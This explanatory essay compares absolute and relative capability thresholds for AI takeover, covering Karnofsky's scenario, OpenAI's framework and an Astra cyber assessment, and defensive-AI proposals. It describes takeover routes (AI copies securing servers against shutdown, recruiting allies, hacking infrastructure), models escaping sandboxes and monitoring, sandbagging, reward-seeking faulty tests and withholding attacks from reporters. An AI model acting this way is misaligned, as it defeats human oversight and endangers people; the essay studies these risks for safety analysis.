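# Absolute and relative capability requirements for AI takeover when defenders also use advanced AI

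## Two baselines for stating what a takeover requires

In an AI takeover, a misaligned AI gains lasting control over the world against human will. An AI is misaligned if it pursues goals that its developers and users did not intend and would reject. Researchers who think a takeover is possible tend to describe how capable the AI would have to be by comparing it with people. For example, they might say that an AI that outperforms the best human hackers could take over.

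Even if we assume for now that breaking into computers is enough to take over the world, which is a large assumption, whether an AI that outperforms human hackers could do it depends on who defends the computers. If people alone write and repair the world's software, an AI that finds flaws faster than the best human specialists will keep finding ones that nobody has fixed, and it can be inside banks, power companies and ministries before anyone there notices. If the people who maintain that software have AI of about the same skill, and have spent a year using it to find and repair flaws, the same attacking system will find much less to exploit. It is still better than every human hacker, but that advantage no longer helps it much because the defenders now have similar AI.

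### Absolute, relative and intermediate requirements

An absolute requirement is the level of capability an AI would need to take over, measured against a fixed baseline, usually humanity with today's tools and institutions. A relative requirement is measured against whatever defenders have at the time, including their own AI. The only AI that counts toward this second baseline is "defensive AI", which means AI that defenders can trust enough to use for protection, such as finding software flaws, detecting pathogens or checking claims.

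A little notation makes the difference exact. Let $C_t$ be the capability of the most capable misaligned AI at time $t$. Let $s_t$ be the state of the world it would have to overcome: the defenders, their tools and institutions, and everything they have to protect. Let $T(s)$ be the lowest capability that would suffice for takeover in state $s$. Takeover is possible when

$$C_t \ge T(s_t).$$

The relative requirement is $C_t \ge T(s_t)$, where $C_t$ is the AI's capability at time $t$ and $T(s_t)$ is the capability a takeover requires given the state of the world at that time. An absolute requirement calculates $T$ for one particular state $s_0$, say the world of 2021, and holds it constant, so the test becomes $C_t \ge T(s_0)$. (The symbols are shorthand. Capability is not really one number, since a system can be brilliant at code and poor at persuasion.) A threshold defined against "today's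 humanity" needs a date, because a reader in 2026 who uses one from 2021 is using a value calculated for a different world.

Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, comes close to the absolute form. He is concerned with systems that outperform the best humans at some set of tasks that grant significant power "in today's world", with examples including scientific research, military and political strategy, engineering and persuasion. The benchmark remains the best humans in today's world, whatever AI others have by the time such systems exist. However, this capability is only his entry condition, and he uses separate premises to argue for the loss of human control. He discusses competition for power later, among the ways people might correct the problem.

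The clearest statement of a purely relative requirement is about states rather than AIs. In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) considers whether China would expect to lose its standing if the United States were first to develop artificial superintelligence (ASI). IAPS argues that the outcome depends on the gap in capabilities, and that there is no discrete threshold at which arriving a week earlier brings supremacy. If Chinese systems always stay nearly as good as American ones, IAPS concludes, China is unlikely to lose its power. Replacing the United States with a misaligned AI and China with the defenders gives a relative requirement for takeover.

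An intermediate form holds the defenders at a level of AI that the author specifies, rather than at today's level or whatever level they turn out to have. Vitalik Buterin (2025), in *My response to AI 2027*, applies it to persuasion. He wants to picture a person facing a vastly superhuman persuader with a slightly weaker AI on their side, one that runs on their own device and is loyal to them. The essay *AI offense defense balance in a multipolar world* puts both sides at the same level and considers whether "takeover-level AI" that follows its controllers' intentions could stop takeover-level AI that does not. This label makes the forms easy to confuse, because if the defending systems succeed, the attacker would be at takeover level only in a world without them.

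An intermediate requirement is unclear if the level of defensive AI it stipulates is unclear. For example, "AI as good as the attacker's" doesn't specify how many of the targets run it or what it is allowed to do. As the same essay notes, a defensive AI that behaves as its legally liable owners wish would have to obey the law, while a misaligned attacker would not.

Applied to the hackers, the three forms come out like this:

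- Absolute: an AI that outperforms the best human hackers could take over the world as it stood in 2021.
- Intermediate: an AI that outperforms the best human hackers could take over a world in which every maintainer of critical software has trustworthy AI one year behind the attacker's.
- Relative: an AI could take over by hacking once it is far enough ahead of whatever then protects the computers it needs.

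The absolute version can be true of a system even when the intermediate version is false. Testing the AI by itself cannot show whether the relative version is true.

### Superpowers and supercapabilities

Much of the vocabulary comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014), including the term "decisive strategic advantage" for a superiority large enough to achieve complete world domination. The EA Forum's entry *Decisive strategic advantage* notes that this depends on the agent's situation, since a technology that would have let its owner dominate the world in the year 1000 might no longer be sufficient today. It adds that domination may be a much higher bar than destruction or the threat of it, because a dominant agent might have to be safe from every existing or future attack. A list of an AI's skills therefore cannot establish that it has a decisive strategic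 advantage, because that also depends on what everyone else can do.

Bostrom's "cognitive superpowers" are also relative, although this is easier to miss. *Superintelligence 8*, a summary of the relevant chapter for an online reading group, lists the six he considers most useful to an AI that aims to control the world: intelligence amplification (making itself smarter), strategizing, social manipulation, hacking, technology research and economic productivity. An agent has one of these superpowers only if its capabilities in that area "substantially exceed the combined capabilities of the rest of the global civilization", so at most one agent can have a given superpower at a time. Bostrom states this requirement some ten pages after he first describes a superpower as belonging to a system that "sufficiently excels" at one of these tasks, which sounds absolute.

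Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, proposed a second word to distinguish the two readings. He uses "supercapabilities" for capabilities that are enormous by present standards, and "superpowers" for strategically relevant capabilities far beyond those of an agent's contemporaries, who may themselves be superintelligent. On his account, superintelligence reliably leads to supercapabilities, but superpowers also require that nobody else has comparable capabilities. Whether that situation arises depends on the path development takes, and he thinks it may partly be a matter of choice.

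An example with invented numbers shows the difference. Suppose an AI can find 100 serious, exploitable flaws a month in widely used software, while all the world's human specialists together find 5.

In a world without other advanced AI, the rest of civilization has only those specialists. The AI finds twenty times as many flaws as everyone else combined, so it has a hacking superpower.

In a world where software companies and governments run several systems of similar skill, the rest of civilization finds, say, 300 flaws a month. The AI, whose skill is unchanged, still has a supercapability because it finds twenty times as many flaws as all human specialists together. But it doesn't have a superpower, because it now finds only a third as many as everyone else combined. It may also be unable to break into some targets at all. Drexler notes that practical operating systems with mathematically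 provable security guarantees already exist, and skill at finding flaws is of no use against a guarantee that really covers the attack.

Bostrom's definition compares an agent's skill with the skill of others, but a takeover depends on the obstacles actually in the way. In the example, if there are still 300 flaws a month but the repairs reach only the large technology companies, hospitals and water utilities go on running the old software. The AI still has no superpower, because others can match its skill, but it gets into the hospitals anyway. The lack of a superpower therefore does not prove that a world is safe, so $s$ in the formula above has to cover what the defenders have installed as well as what they are able to do.

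### Two questions that often run together

People who disagree about what a takeover requires are often arguing about two questions at once. The first is which baseline a requirement should use, meaning which state of the world to assume when working out $T$. This is a question about how to state and use claims, and the answer may depend on their purpose. The second is whether defensive AI will make takeover harder, which is a forecast about $T(s_t)$. The weak form of this forecast is that the threshold will be higher than it would be for today's humanity. The strong form is that it will stay above whatever the most capable misaligned AI can do.

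The choice of baseline is separate from the question of how well defense will work. Someone who insists on the relative baseline may still be very pessimistic, because they expect defenders to do badly or society to make itself easier to attack. The fixed baseline can also appeal to people who expect defensive AI to help a great deal, perhaps because it is the only one that anybody can measure now.

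An exchange from July 2025 illustrates the difference between the two baselines. *AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and others had released that April, has an ending in which misaligned AI kills nearly everyone in 2030. Buterin objected to its baseline, arguing that the scenario lets the leading AI's powers grow without restraint while everyone else's defenses stay roughly where they were, even though cancer has been cured in that world by 2029. In the discussion thread *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, Kokotajlo (2025) agreed that careful countermeasures could foil any particular plan of attack, such as a bioweapon, and that a rival company with an aligned superintelligence could deploy them quickly enough. But he didn't expect such a rival to exist. He predicted that power would be too concentrated by then, and that trustworthy AI six months behind would probably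 lose. Both of them therefore measure the attacker against defenders who may have advanced AI, but they disagree about what those defenders will actually have.

Other authors take the questions one after the other. Holden Karnofsky's essay *AI could defeat all of us combined* starts with a comparison to a huge, fast-growing population of highly skilled humans on another planet who try to bring down civilization using only the Internet. The comparison gives the people on Earth no AI. The essay then considers the objection that many companies and governments will have AI and so hold each other in balance. This order is fine as long as readers notice that the objection changes $s$, and so doesn't show that Karnofsky was wrong about the world he started with. The reply that defenders will be too slow is a claim about the relative threshold, so it needs its own evidence and doesn't support using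 a fixed baseline.

### Three positions, and the terms on which they turn

The literature offers three main positions. The first is that requirements should be stated against a fixed baseline, today's humanity, because people can study it but can only guess at future defenses. The second is that defensive AI will mean an attacker needs far more capability than it would against today's humanity. Drexler even describes a well-prepared world that superintelligent agents could not take over. The third is that defensive AI will arrive too late, protect too few targets or be too weak to stop the most capable misaligned systems. The first position is about how to state a requirement and the other two are forecasts, so a person can combine the first with either of them.

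The forecasts disagree mostly about a few quantities. One is the lead, which is how far the most capable misaligned AI is ahead of the best AI that defenders can trust, measured in months of progress or in capability. A rival company's equally capable system does not shorten the lead if it is also misaligned. The capability gap that a lead in months represents depends on how fast AI is progressing. If progress doubles in speed, a six-month lead represents twice the gap.

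The diffusion lag is the time between when a defensive capability first exists and when it protects the organizations that need it. This lag adds to the attacker's lead. If defenders obtain AI at a given skill level six months after the attacker, and a hospital gets the resulting repairs eighteen months later, the hospital is two years behind, however advanced the best defenses are elsewhere.

The offense-defense balance is how much an attacker must spend to overcome a given amount of defensive spending. If $1 million of attack spending defeats $10 million of defensive spending, the balance favors offense, and defenders can lose even with AI as good as the attacker's. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines the balance more loosely, as the relative advantage between attackers and defenders, and warns that work on defense can shift it unpredictably. A tool that finds software flaws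 for developers to fix will also find flaws for attackers to exploit.

The attack surface is the set of all points at which someone can attack a system or a society, and ordinary decisions can enlarge it. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) describes how people could create a state of vulnerability, for example by giving an advanced AI system a high-stakes role and critical permissions. $T(s_t)$ then falls even though no AI has become more capable. The relative threshold can therefore be below the absolute one as well as above it, which the phrase "raising the bar" tends to obscure.

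An AI's time horizon is the length of task, measured in skilled-human time, that it completes at a stated success rate. An AI with a time horizon of ten hours at 50 percent succeeds about half the time on tasks that take a skilled person ten hours. This measure does not account for defenders unless the tasks themselves include an opponent. A lengthening time horizon is therefore evidence about the AI's capability, $C_t$, but does not determine the takeover threshold, $T(s_t)$. A danger window is a period in which a misaligned AI could take over because its capability exceeds the threshold at that time, so dating one requires estimates of both.

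## The case for measuring against today's humanity

A company that has a new model to assess this month can only try it against software, people and institutions that exist. It cannot run a test against the defenses of 2030. The plainest reason for stating a takeover requirement against a fixed baseline is therefore that somebody can check it. To find out whether a model helps novices with a dangerous laboratory task, for example, researchers can give one group of volunteers the model and another group only the tools of an agreed year, and compare how far each group gets. (This becomes harder to stage as time passes. A control group in 2026 has to do without the AI summaries that search engines now put above their results.)

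A fixed baseline also excludes defenses that nobody has built yet. Suppose a company wants to release a model that is good at hacking power stations. If the company may count future defenses, it can argue that AI will have repaired the control software before anyone misuses the model, and nobody can refute this on the day of release. A fixed baseline rules out this argument because the company must assess the model against the software that power stations run now.

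A fixed baseline also makes it easier to compare years, while a moving one can hide a large increase in risk. Suppose a novice has a 2 percent chance of completing a dangerous task with the tools of 2021, and three successive models raise this to 4, 6 and 8 percent. A company that acts on increases of 5 points or more won't act if it compares each model with its predecessor, because each adds only 2 points. If it compares them with the 2021 tools, it will act on the third model, which adds 6 points.

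The remaining argument is that a fixed baseline errs on the safe side, but this holds only if defenses improve. In that case, the real threshold $T(s_t)$ rises above $T(s_0)$, so a model reaches the fixed threshold before it could take over, and people get an early warning.

### Karnofsky's argument from numbers

Karnofsky's 2022 essay *AI could defeat all of us combined* argues for its title claim without assuming an AI much cleverer than people. He assumes, without defending it there, that people consistently build AI systems with human-like research and planning abilities, and that these systems coordinate to overthrow humanity. Each system can do roughly what a person working remotely from a computer can do. He then asks only whether they would win, meaning that they could kill, enslave or forcibly contain everyone.

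The numbers come from Ajeya Cotra's "biological anchors" report, which estimates how much computing power it would take to train and to run such a system. Karnofsky assumes that the system arrives around 2036, that training it takes $10^{30}$ operations and that running one copy takes $10^{14}$ operations per second. Training costs far more than running, so whoever trained the system could use the same amount of computing power to run a great many copies:

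$$\frac{10^{30}\ \text{operations}}{10^{14}\ \text{operations per second}} = 10^{16}\ \text{seconds} \approx 300\ \text{million years}.$$

That is about 300 million copies, each working for a year. Karnofsky puts this at more than 100 times the number of active and reserve personnel in the US armed forces, and at 5 to 10 percent of the world's working-age population of about 5 billion.

The copies then do paid work and use the money to rent more hardware, while some of them research how to run more copies on the hardware they already have. Karnofsky thinks this could quickly lead to billions of AIs, with an economy at least as big as the human one.

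People could still switch off the servers, so the AIs need somewhere to run that is safe from shutdown. They might recruit human allies to rent property for them, make a deal with a government, or take over a company's servers while appearing to still do the company's work. A fairly modest site could house a large population of AIs, which could then develop weapons, build military equipment and break into the computers that control everyone else's equipment.

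The figure of 300 million is uncertain. Karnofsky assumes that running each copy takes a tenth of the computing power in Cotra's central estimate, and using her estimate for this alone would reduce the number of copies to about 30 million. He says that using her central estimates throughout would strengthen his point, but that it would then apply to a later date. Even 300 million workers are a small minority beside 5 billion, so the argument depends on the growth that follows and on nobody stopping it.

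Karnofsky replies to the balance-of-power objection that rival AIs do not help if AIs as a group want something different from what humans want and will cooperate to get it. In that case, the total number and resources of AIs compared with humans are what matter. He adds that an attack is especially likely to work if the AIs people were trying to use for help are taking part in it.

So the world he describes is full of AI, but the defenders can trust none of it. In the formula, he sets the amount of defensive AI to zero, which leaves humanity with roughly today's abilities. The premise that defenders can trust no AI is a substantive claim about the future, and a reader who rejects it has no reason to accept his conclusion for a world in which some AI stays loyal.

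If half of the 300 million copies were instead trustworthy, 150 million attackers would face 150 million defenders and several billion people. The trustworthy copies could also earn money, rent hardware and watch the servers for intruders. The assumption that either all the copies are trustworthy or none are is most plausible when they all come from one training run, because a flaw in one copy's goals is probably present in all of them. It is less plausible for systems trained separately by several companies, although similar methods might produce similar flaws.

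Karnofsky also considers a world where people create very few AIs, and a single system might break into enough servers to copy itself, recruit a few allies and grow from there. He worries about this because, as he understands it, cybersecurity is currently weak enough that reasonably competent people can find many security holes. This part of his case does use 2022 as its baseline, and better software would weaken it more directly than any other part.

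### The baselines in OpenAI's framework

AI developers have had to choose baselines for the capability thresholds in their safety frameworks, which trigger extra precautions when a model crosses them. The thresholds in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) concern severe harm, defined as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. Such harm is far short of takeover, but the choice between baselines is the same. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) still called the framework the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks from advanced AI.

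OpenAI tracks a capability only if it could lead to a "net new" outcome, one that people could not bring about without frontier AI, using existing tools (for example, those available as of 2021). Each tracked capability has a "High" level, at which a model significantly increases existing risks, and a "Critical" level, at which the model creates a meaningful risk of a new kind of threat.

| Threshold | What a model has to do | Baseline |
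|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical, High | Give novices meaningful help in creating known threats, beyond the tools of 2021 | Fixed at 2021 |
| Biological and chemical, Critical | Enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or carry out the whole process without people | No date |
| Cybersecurity, High | Automate whole operations against "reasonably hardened targets", or automate finding and exploiting useful flaws | No date |
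| Cybersecurity, Critical | Find and exploit unknown flaws in many hardened critical systems, or devise and execute new attack strategies against hardened targets, without human guidance | No date |
| AI self-improvement, High | Help OpenAI's researchers as much as a strong mid-career engineer for each would, relative to 2024 | Fixed at 2024 |
| AI self-improvement, Critical | Act as a superhuman research scientist, or sustain progress at five times the 2024 speed for several months | Second test fixed at 2024 |

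The dated thresholds stay the same as defenses improve, as a fixed baseline should. A model that helps a novice more than the tools of 2021 did will still do so in 2030, even if vaccines and pathogen detectors have made what the novice makes much less dangerous.

The cybersecurity thresholds differ from the other entries in the table because they use the word "hardened". OpenAI does not say which year's standards apply, and what counts as hardened changes as maintainers find flaws and attackers learn. In a later post about cyber resilience, OpenAI explained the High level in terms of "well-defended systems", which is ambiguous in the same way. The thresholds could refer to systems hardened by the standards of 2025 or by those at the time of the test, in which case they are relative.

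Under the framework, if another developer releases a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may also adjust the safeguards it requires of its own models in that area, but the capability thresholds stay the same. OpenAI has to rigorously confirm that such a release has happened, judge that the adjustment doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk, announce the adjustment publicly and remain more protective than the other developer.

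This clause may seem odd, because OpenAI may require less of itself after a competitor's reckless release has made the world more dangerous. The reason is that OpenAI's own safeguards can no longer prevent as much of the harm. That can make sense for a company working out how much risk its own model adds, but it would be a bad way to work out whether an AI could take over. A second dangerous system doesn't help the defenders, and it leaves them worse off if the two systems cooperate.

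In November 2026 OpenAI proposed industry-wide limits on how far AI may surpass human capabilities. Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) describes the limits as designed so that they could change as safeguards improve and human capabilities grow. The measure of AI capabilities would be much steadier. OpenAI suggested using perplexity, which reflects how accurately a model predicts the next piece of text, alongside other evaluations.

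It is unclear whether a person with a better AI assistant counts as a more capable person. If so, each improvement in assistants would justify a higher limit for the next model. OpenAI has some precedent for counting the assistance. *Superintelligence AI can outperform smartest humans using AI* (Tiwari, 2026) summarizes an OpenAI policy report in which superintelligence outperforms the smartest humans even when they have AI to help them. For a takeover threshold, only assistants that people can trust should count. *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (NDTV Profit, 2026) reproduces a post in which Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called the limits a high-level idea whose details will matter a lot.

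### Would AI-hardened targets have changed the Astra verdict?

The lack of a date attached to the word "hardened" mattered in practice when OpenAI assessed GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI first said publicly on 7 August, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), that it could not rule out the Critical level. It had placed earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, no higher than High. On 1 September, in *Path to Astra* (2026), it designated Astra its first Critical model.

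OpenAI wrote in 2025 that it expected to update the framework before any model got this far. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI was rewriting it, after the doubts about Astra and after another OpenAI model breached the AI company Hugging Face. But the two conditions OpenAI applied to Astra on 1 September were still those from 2025, and meeting either one is enough.

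Astra scored 100 percent on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws into working attacks. Because such flaws may appear in a model's training data, OpenAI built a newer test from 20 serious, more recently disclosed flaws in V8, the JavaScript engine in Google's Chrome browser. OpenAI reports that Astra succeeded in running its own code much more often than GPT-5.6 Sol did, and that it found and used two previously unknown flaws during the test.

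The evidence closest to the Critical conditions came from expert-led assessments. Astra found unknown flaws in a hardened browser and linked them into an attack that ran commands on the computer when the browser opened a web page file. It also combined several flaws in a hardened operating system to go from an ordinary user account to full administrative control.

OpenAI doesn't say whether the makers of these products had already searched them for flaws with AI, or how good that AI was. If they had used GPT-5.6 Sol and fixed everything it found, Astra would probably still have found flaws that Sol missed, because it is considerably better at finding and exploiting them, and the Critical rating would stand. If they had used Astra itself for several months, it would surely find less in the same test. It might still find enough for a Critical rating, depending on how quickly repeated searches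 stop finding new flaws and how many the maintainers introduce in the meantime.

Figures from a related model suggest that there were many undiscovered flaws to find. CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* gives OpenAI's counts for a specialized system that OpenAI released to selected customers in November 2026. OpenAI's researchers used the system to find 81 previously unknown flaws in the Firefox browser that Mozilla, its maker, rated as high severity. The system also helped them develop working attacks for 948 flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, 588 of them previously unknown.

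This sort of hardening has started. Mozilla has begun to release fixes, and OpenAI has sent the Linux maintainers 304 critical findings with proposed patches. Repairing one flaw can break an attack that needs several in sequence, which favors the defenders, but an attacker with hundreds of other flaws available may find a substitute. Running the same model again on the repaired versions would test this directly, by showing whether it finds, say, fifty serious flaws or five. CNA's figures don't include a second run of this kind.

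The "Critical" rating does not come with a date. If repairs reversed that rating, Astra would most likely drop only to High, which requires success against "reasonably hardened" targets or the automated exploitation of useful flaws. OpenAI would still need safeguards before releasing it, but its framework would no longer require the extra safeguards that Critical models need during development. Astra would be unchanged and just as dangerous to any hospital that had not installed the repairs. The Critical conditions concern only hardened systems, so they leave out the targets that are easiest to attack.

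OpenAI could remove much of the ambiguity by recording which versions of the software Astra attacked and which AI systems had already searched them. The rating would then remain true of those versions, and others could repeat the test on newer ones.

For takeover, the security of OpenAI's own computers may matter more than the security of people's browsers. OpenAI's framework notes that a model able to get past its sandboxes (isolated environments for running untrusted programs) and monitoring could compromise the company's ability to track every other risk. Unlike a hospital that has to wait for scheduled maintenance, OpenAI can harden these defenses before it trains its next model, so a threshold based on last year's defenses could soon be out of date.

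### When the fixed baseline gives a late warning

A test against a fixed base year is cautious only as long as the world is at least as hard to take over as it was that year. Suppose the takeover threshold in the base year was 100 on an invented scale. If AI-assisted repairs later raise the threshold to 150, the test still flags an AI at 100, before it could take over. If companies and governments instead give AI systems control of things that people used to run, the threshold might fall to 70, and an AI at 80 would pass the test despite being able to take over.

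Karnofsky's scenario gives a reason to doubt that future society will be harder for AI to defeat than today's. He expects people to do most of the work of making AI numerous and powerful, because it is profitable, and to put it in charge of large numbers of robots and perhaps weapons. In this respect, the society his AIs defeat is weaker than society was in 2022, when his essay appeared. He doesn't think restraint would solve the problem, since a lone AI in a world with few others would have little competition for server space. But a 2022 baseline leaves out the robots and weapons either way.

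Evaluators can also underestimate the AI's capability. OpenAI treats any single round of testing as a lower bound, because better scaffolding (the software that gives a model tools and organizes its work) can reveal abilities that the test missed. It tries to compensate by testing with the strongest settings and with versions that almost never refuse. If a model deliberately underperforms, OpenAI says it will find a way around this or use a conservative upper bound on the model's abilities. These precautions are still necessary with a fixed baseline and would be just as useful with a relative one.

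Early warnings can also hinder defenders. With Astra, OpenAI expected its safeguards to cause more friction at launch than it ultimately intends, and warned that the extra checks could slow or stop legitimate work, including defensive cybersecurity. It initially limited advanced cybersecurity work to a small group of testers. That may well be the right decision for a model that can break into hardened systems, but some defenders must wait longer for a tool that could find their flaws before attackers do. The fixed baseline was supposed to be cautious because defenses would improve, yet precautions based on today's defenses can slow that improvement.

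## The case that aligned AI raises the bar

Several researchers have argued that an attacker able to overcome the world of 2021 may fail against defenders who have aligned AI, or at least AI that is safe enough to use for protection. Their arguments differ a good deal, but they draw on the same five premises:

- Defenders have capable AI before any misaligned AI can take over, or at least at the same time.
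- They can trust it.
- They have more resources to put into defense than the attacker can put into attack.
- Those resources buy protection, because attacking is not overwhelmingly cheaper than defending.
- The protection is in place before the attack comes.

The weak claim, that defensive AI raises the threshold at all, does not require all five premises. Defenders with a tenth of the attacker's resources still raise the threshold if their AI repairs some flaws in time and nothing else gets worse. The strong claim, that defensive AI raises the threshold enough to prevent takeover, requires close to all five. A reader who gives each premise an 80 percent chance and treats them as independent would give the strong claim a 33 percent chance ($0.8^5$). That estimate is probably too low, because an advantage in one area can make up for a shortfall in another. For instance, if protection takes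 a lot of resources, defenders who have far more than the attacker may still be able to provide it.

### Preparing before there is an opponent

Drexler gave the most complete version of the argument in 2019, in a section of his report on why superintelligent agents need not threaten world stability. The argument depends on his forecast that people will build AI services, which are systems that each perform a bounded task such as translating a text or designing a machine part. One such task is developing new services, so the services could collectively become superintelligent before anyone builds a general agent with its own goals. Such an agent would then appear in a world that already has superintelligent engineering.

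Drexler calls the work that people could do in the meantime "unopposed preparation". The attacker does not exist yet, so it cannot interfere while they take four steps:

1. They hold design contests in simulation. AI systems on a red team look for ways to attack, and systems on a blue team look for defenses that block those attacks with an ample margin of safety.
2. They deploy security services based on the results, with more physical and computing resources than the contests showed to be necessary.
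3. They keep watch on physical activity, closely enough to put an upper limit on what an untrustworthy actor could have built.
4. They use the security services to stop threats. Drexler hopes that good design would allow mild interventions, since crude measures might require strong ones or tight limits on what people may own.

The simulated contests can give attackers technology that nobody has yet, and give defenders whatever advantage in quantity the planners expect to have. For example, the red team might get a drone that no present factory could make, while the blue team gets a thousand machines for every drone. If the blue team still loses, the planners know that they need a different design because spending more on the old one won't help.

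Drexler thinks a civilization could devote enormous resources to this work. But thorough contests would have to cover nearly every physically possible technology, at least on paper, because the blue team cannot prepare for an attack that no red team thought of.

He calls this an abstract sketch and sets aside the politics, including how rival powers would come to agree to it. The conditional claim is hard to fault, since a world that had taken these steps would be much harder to take over than today's. But there may not be time to take them.

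Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at Harvard, expects no such interval. *Six Thoughts On AI Safety* (Barak, 2025) criticizes a different plan, in which an AI scientist solves AI safety before anyone deploys powerful agents, but his reasons apply here too. He expects AI to improve continuously, without a distinct moment when it reaches the human level, because it becomes good at some things long before others and many companies in many countries develop and deploy it at once. He thinks people will already be using AI in applications with huge potential for harm by the time a superhuman safety researcher exists. He would therefore reserve a fixed and sufficiently high share of computing power for safety at all times, instead of setting aside a period for it.

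GPT-6 Astra fits Barak's expectation better than Drexler's, because the same general model both finds flaws and exploits them. Defenders can use it for narrow tasks, as Drexler would want, but they had not had years of superintelligent services before it arrived.

Buterin's argument requires a much smaller head start, perhaps none. He argues that if the strongest AI in *AI 2027* can turn the world's forests and fields into factories and solar farms by 2030, the second-strongest can equip buildings with sensors, lamps and filters against airborne disease by then. He agrees that many of his countermeasures would be unrealistic to deploy quickly today. His objection that the scenario gives defenders too little of the technology it describes is a good one against the scenario as written, but it does not establish that people will be able to trust the second-strongest AI.

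### Trusting the AI that does the defending

Drexler says his plan "does not presuppose a solution to AGI alignment" (AGI is artificial general intelligence). Designing a defense, testing it and carrying out a security policy are bounded tasks that don't require an agent with goals for the whole world. Developers can also make systems of similar ability compete. If one red-team system holds back its best attack, a competitor that reports the attack scores better, and the developers keep the competitor.

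This avoids having to give an all-powerful agent exactly the right values. However, the services still have to be reliable, and competition exposes a system that is holding back, but only if at least one competitor is not. Drexler considers collusion between AI systems fragile and easy to disrupt. But systems with similar training might miss the same attacks, or choose not to report them, without colluding.

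In *AI will change the world, but won't take it over* (2022), Barak and Edelman argue that how far people can trust an AI depends on how long-term its goals are. An AI with a short-term goal might write a program that passes certain tests, or design a bridge that carries a given amount of traffic at the lowest cost. People can judge such work on its own merits. A long-term goal, such as running a company for a decade or taking over the world, requires a strategy that nobody can judge with confidence until someone has carried it out.

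Barak and Edelman accept that a powerful AI with long-term goals may exist one day, but argue that people would lose control to it only if it were more powerful than future humans assisted by AI with short-term goals. They compare two firms, one with a human chief executive and AI engineers and advisers, the other run entirely by AI. Both firms can have equally good engineers, so the all-AI firm needs a large advantage in strategy to win. They doubt that it would have one, because the world is so unpredictable that extra intelligence adds little beyond some horizon, as with weather forecasts.

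Their evidence includes Swedish men's scores on army entrance tests. Chief executives of firms with at least 250 employees scored about 0.85 standard deviations above the average, and doctors about 1.2. If intelligence mattered most for long-range decisions, the executives should score higher than the doctors. This is weak evidence about AI, because the differences among Swedish executives and doctors are small compared with those at issue, and a takeover might consist of many short tasks, such as breaking into a server and copying files.

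A footnote in the same essay supports the opposite view. Teams of humans and chess programs consistently beat programs playing alone in the 1990s and 2000s. Its authors know of no major tournament of this kind since AlphaZero, a much stronger program, presumably because the human no longer adds anything. Running a company is far less predictable than chess, but the human chief executive could eventually become unnecessary too.

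Whether people can trust short-term AI depends on whether training on short tasks keeps its goals short-term. Barak and Edelman reason that a long-term goal will emerge reliably only if it helps with the training objective. They imagine an AI that writes code and also writes the tests for its own future work. It could write a faulty test now, accept a low reward, and collect high rewards later. But training that maximizes the reward for each task separately gives it no reason to do this. They concede that short training episodes might still produce long-term goals by accident, but they expect preventing this to be easier than aligning an AI that is meant to have long-term goals. The approach offers less reassurance as developers train models on longer tasks.

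Yann LeCun, who directed AI research at Facebook, has proposed AI designed solely to stop other AI. Muehlhauser (2016), in *Reply to LeCun on AI safety*, reproduces an early Facebook post in which LeCun suggested that a narrow AI could destroy a malevolent general one. LeCun marked that post as not really serious, but he repeated the idea without that caveat in a 2019 exchange, reproduced as *The fascinating Facebook debate between Yann LeCun, Stuart Russel and Yoshua Bengio*. He wrote that the defensive systems would be more like police than an army, with jurisdiction only over AI systems, not humans.

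Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, had called a similar proposal for protector robots "frankly terrifying". Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with LeCun and Geoffrey Hinton, took Russell to mean that the protectors would have weapons and could be misaligned themselves. LeCun's comparison with the police describes the systems' purpose but does not limit their capabilities, so a system that can shut down any AI in any data center could also shut down one that a hospital relies on.

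LeCun suggested in the same debate that equally powerful AI could set the objectives of other AI. He compared this to a method in which one network generates images and another judges them. Bengio replied that such judges tend to be biased, and that training a generator against a fixed judge doesn't work because the generator settles on one kind of output. This suggests that defenders need to retrain their monitors continually, or an attacker can learn what the monitors miss.

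In *AI and Catastrophic Risk*, Bengio (2023) advocates defensive AI as a "Plan B" in case regulation fails to prevent rogue AI. He argues that people facing an enemy smarter than humans should have help that is also smarter than humans. But he says that nobody yet knows how to build AI that is guaranteed to be safe, and that even a slight misalignment can lead a system to seek power or resist being shut down. His plan therefore depends on trustworthy AI that researchers have yet to produce.

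He proposes a network of nonprofit laboratories in several democracies to do this. Governments would provide most of the money and possibly shared computing resources, but the laboratories would be independent and would work only on defending humanity against rogue AI. Their rules would forbid using AI for military or economic dominance. The laboratories would share their progress with one another, so that any rogue AI one of them produced would face "several good AIs of at least equal capability".

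Sharing methods brings the laboratories' capabilities closer together, but it can also give all their systems the same flaw. Bengio wants the laboratories to pursue different approaches independently. This reduces the danger, but every method they share still makes their systems a little more alike.

Digital Watch's panel summary, *Next Phase of Intelligence*, describes Bengio as the founder of Law Zero, a nonprofit that works on AI reliability and safety. A single nonprofit is still far from a network of laboratories backed by several governments. In *Advanced AI as a Global Public Good and a Global Risk*, Bengio (2025) continues to call for international management, and lists the concentration of power among strong actors as a catastrophic risk alongside rogue AI and destruction by weak actors.

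### How much computing power defense needs

Barak argues that the damage an unaligned agent can do depends on its relative power. His example is North Korea, which has an estimated 50 or more nuclear bombs at least as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima. A country with its technology might have ruled the world two hundred years ago, but today North Korea is poor and isolated. The example is better evidence about takeover than about harm, because other countries have kept North Korea from dominating them but have not removed its ability to kill a great many people. North Korea also differs from an AI in that it cannot copy itself onto foreign computers.

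Barak then treats intelligence, as a first approximation, as something that people can measure in units of computing power. Attackers use some of it to cause harm, defenders use some for safety, and businesses use the rest for profit. If $A$ is the attackers' computing power, $D$ is the defenders', and one unit of attack takes $k$ units of defense to offset, defenders hold out when

$$D > kA.$$

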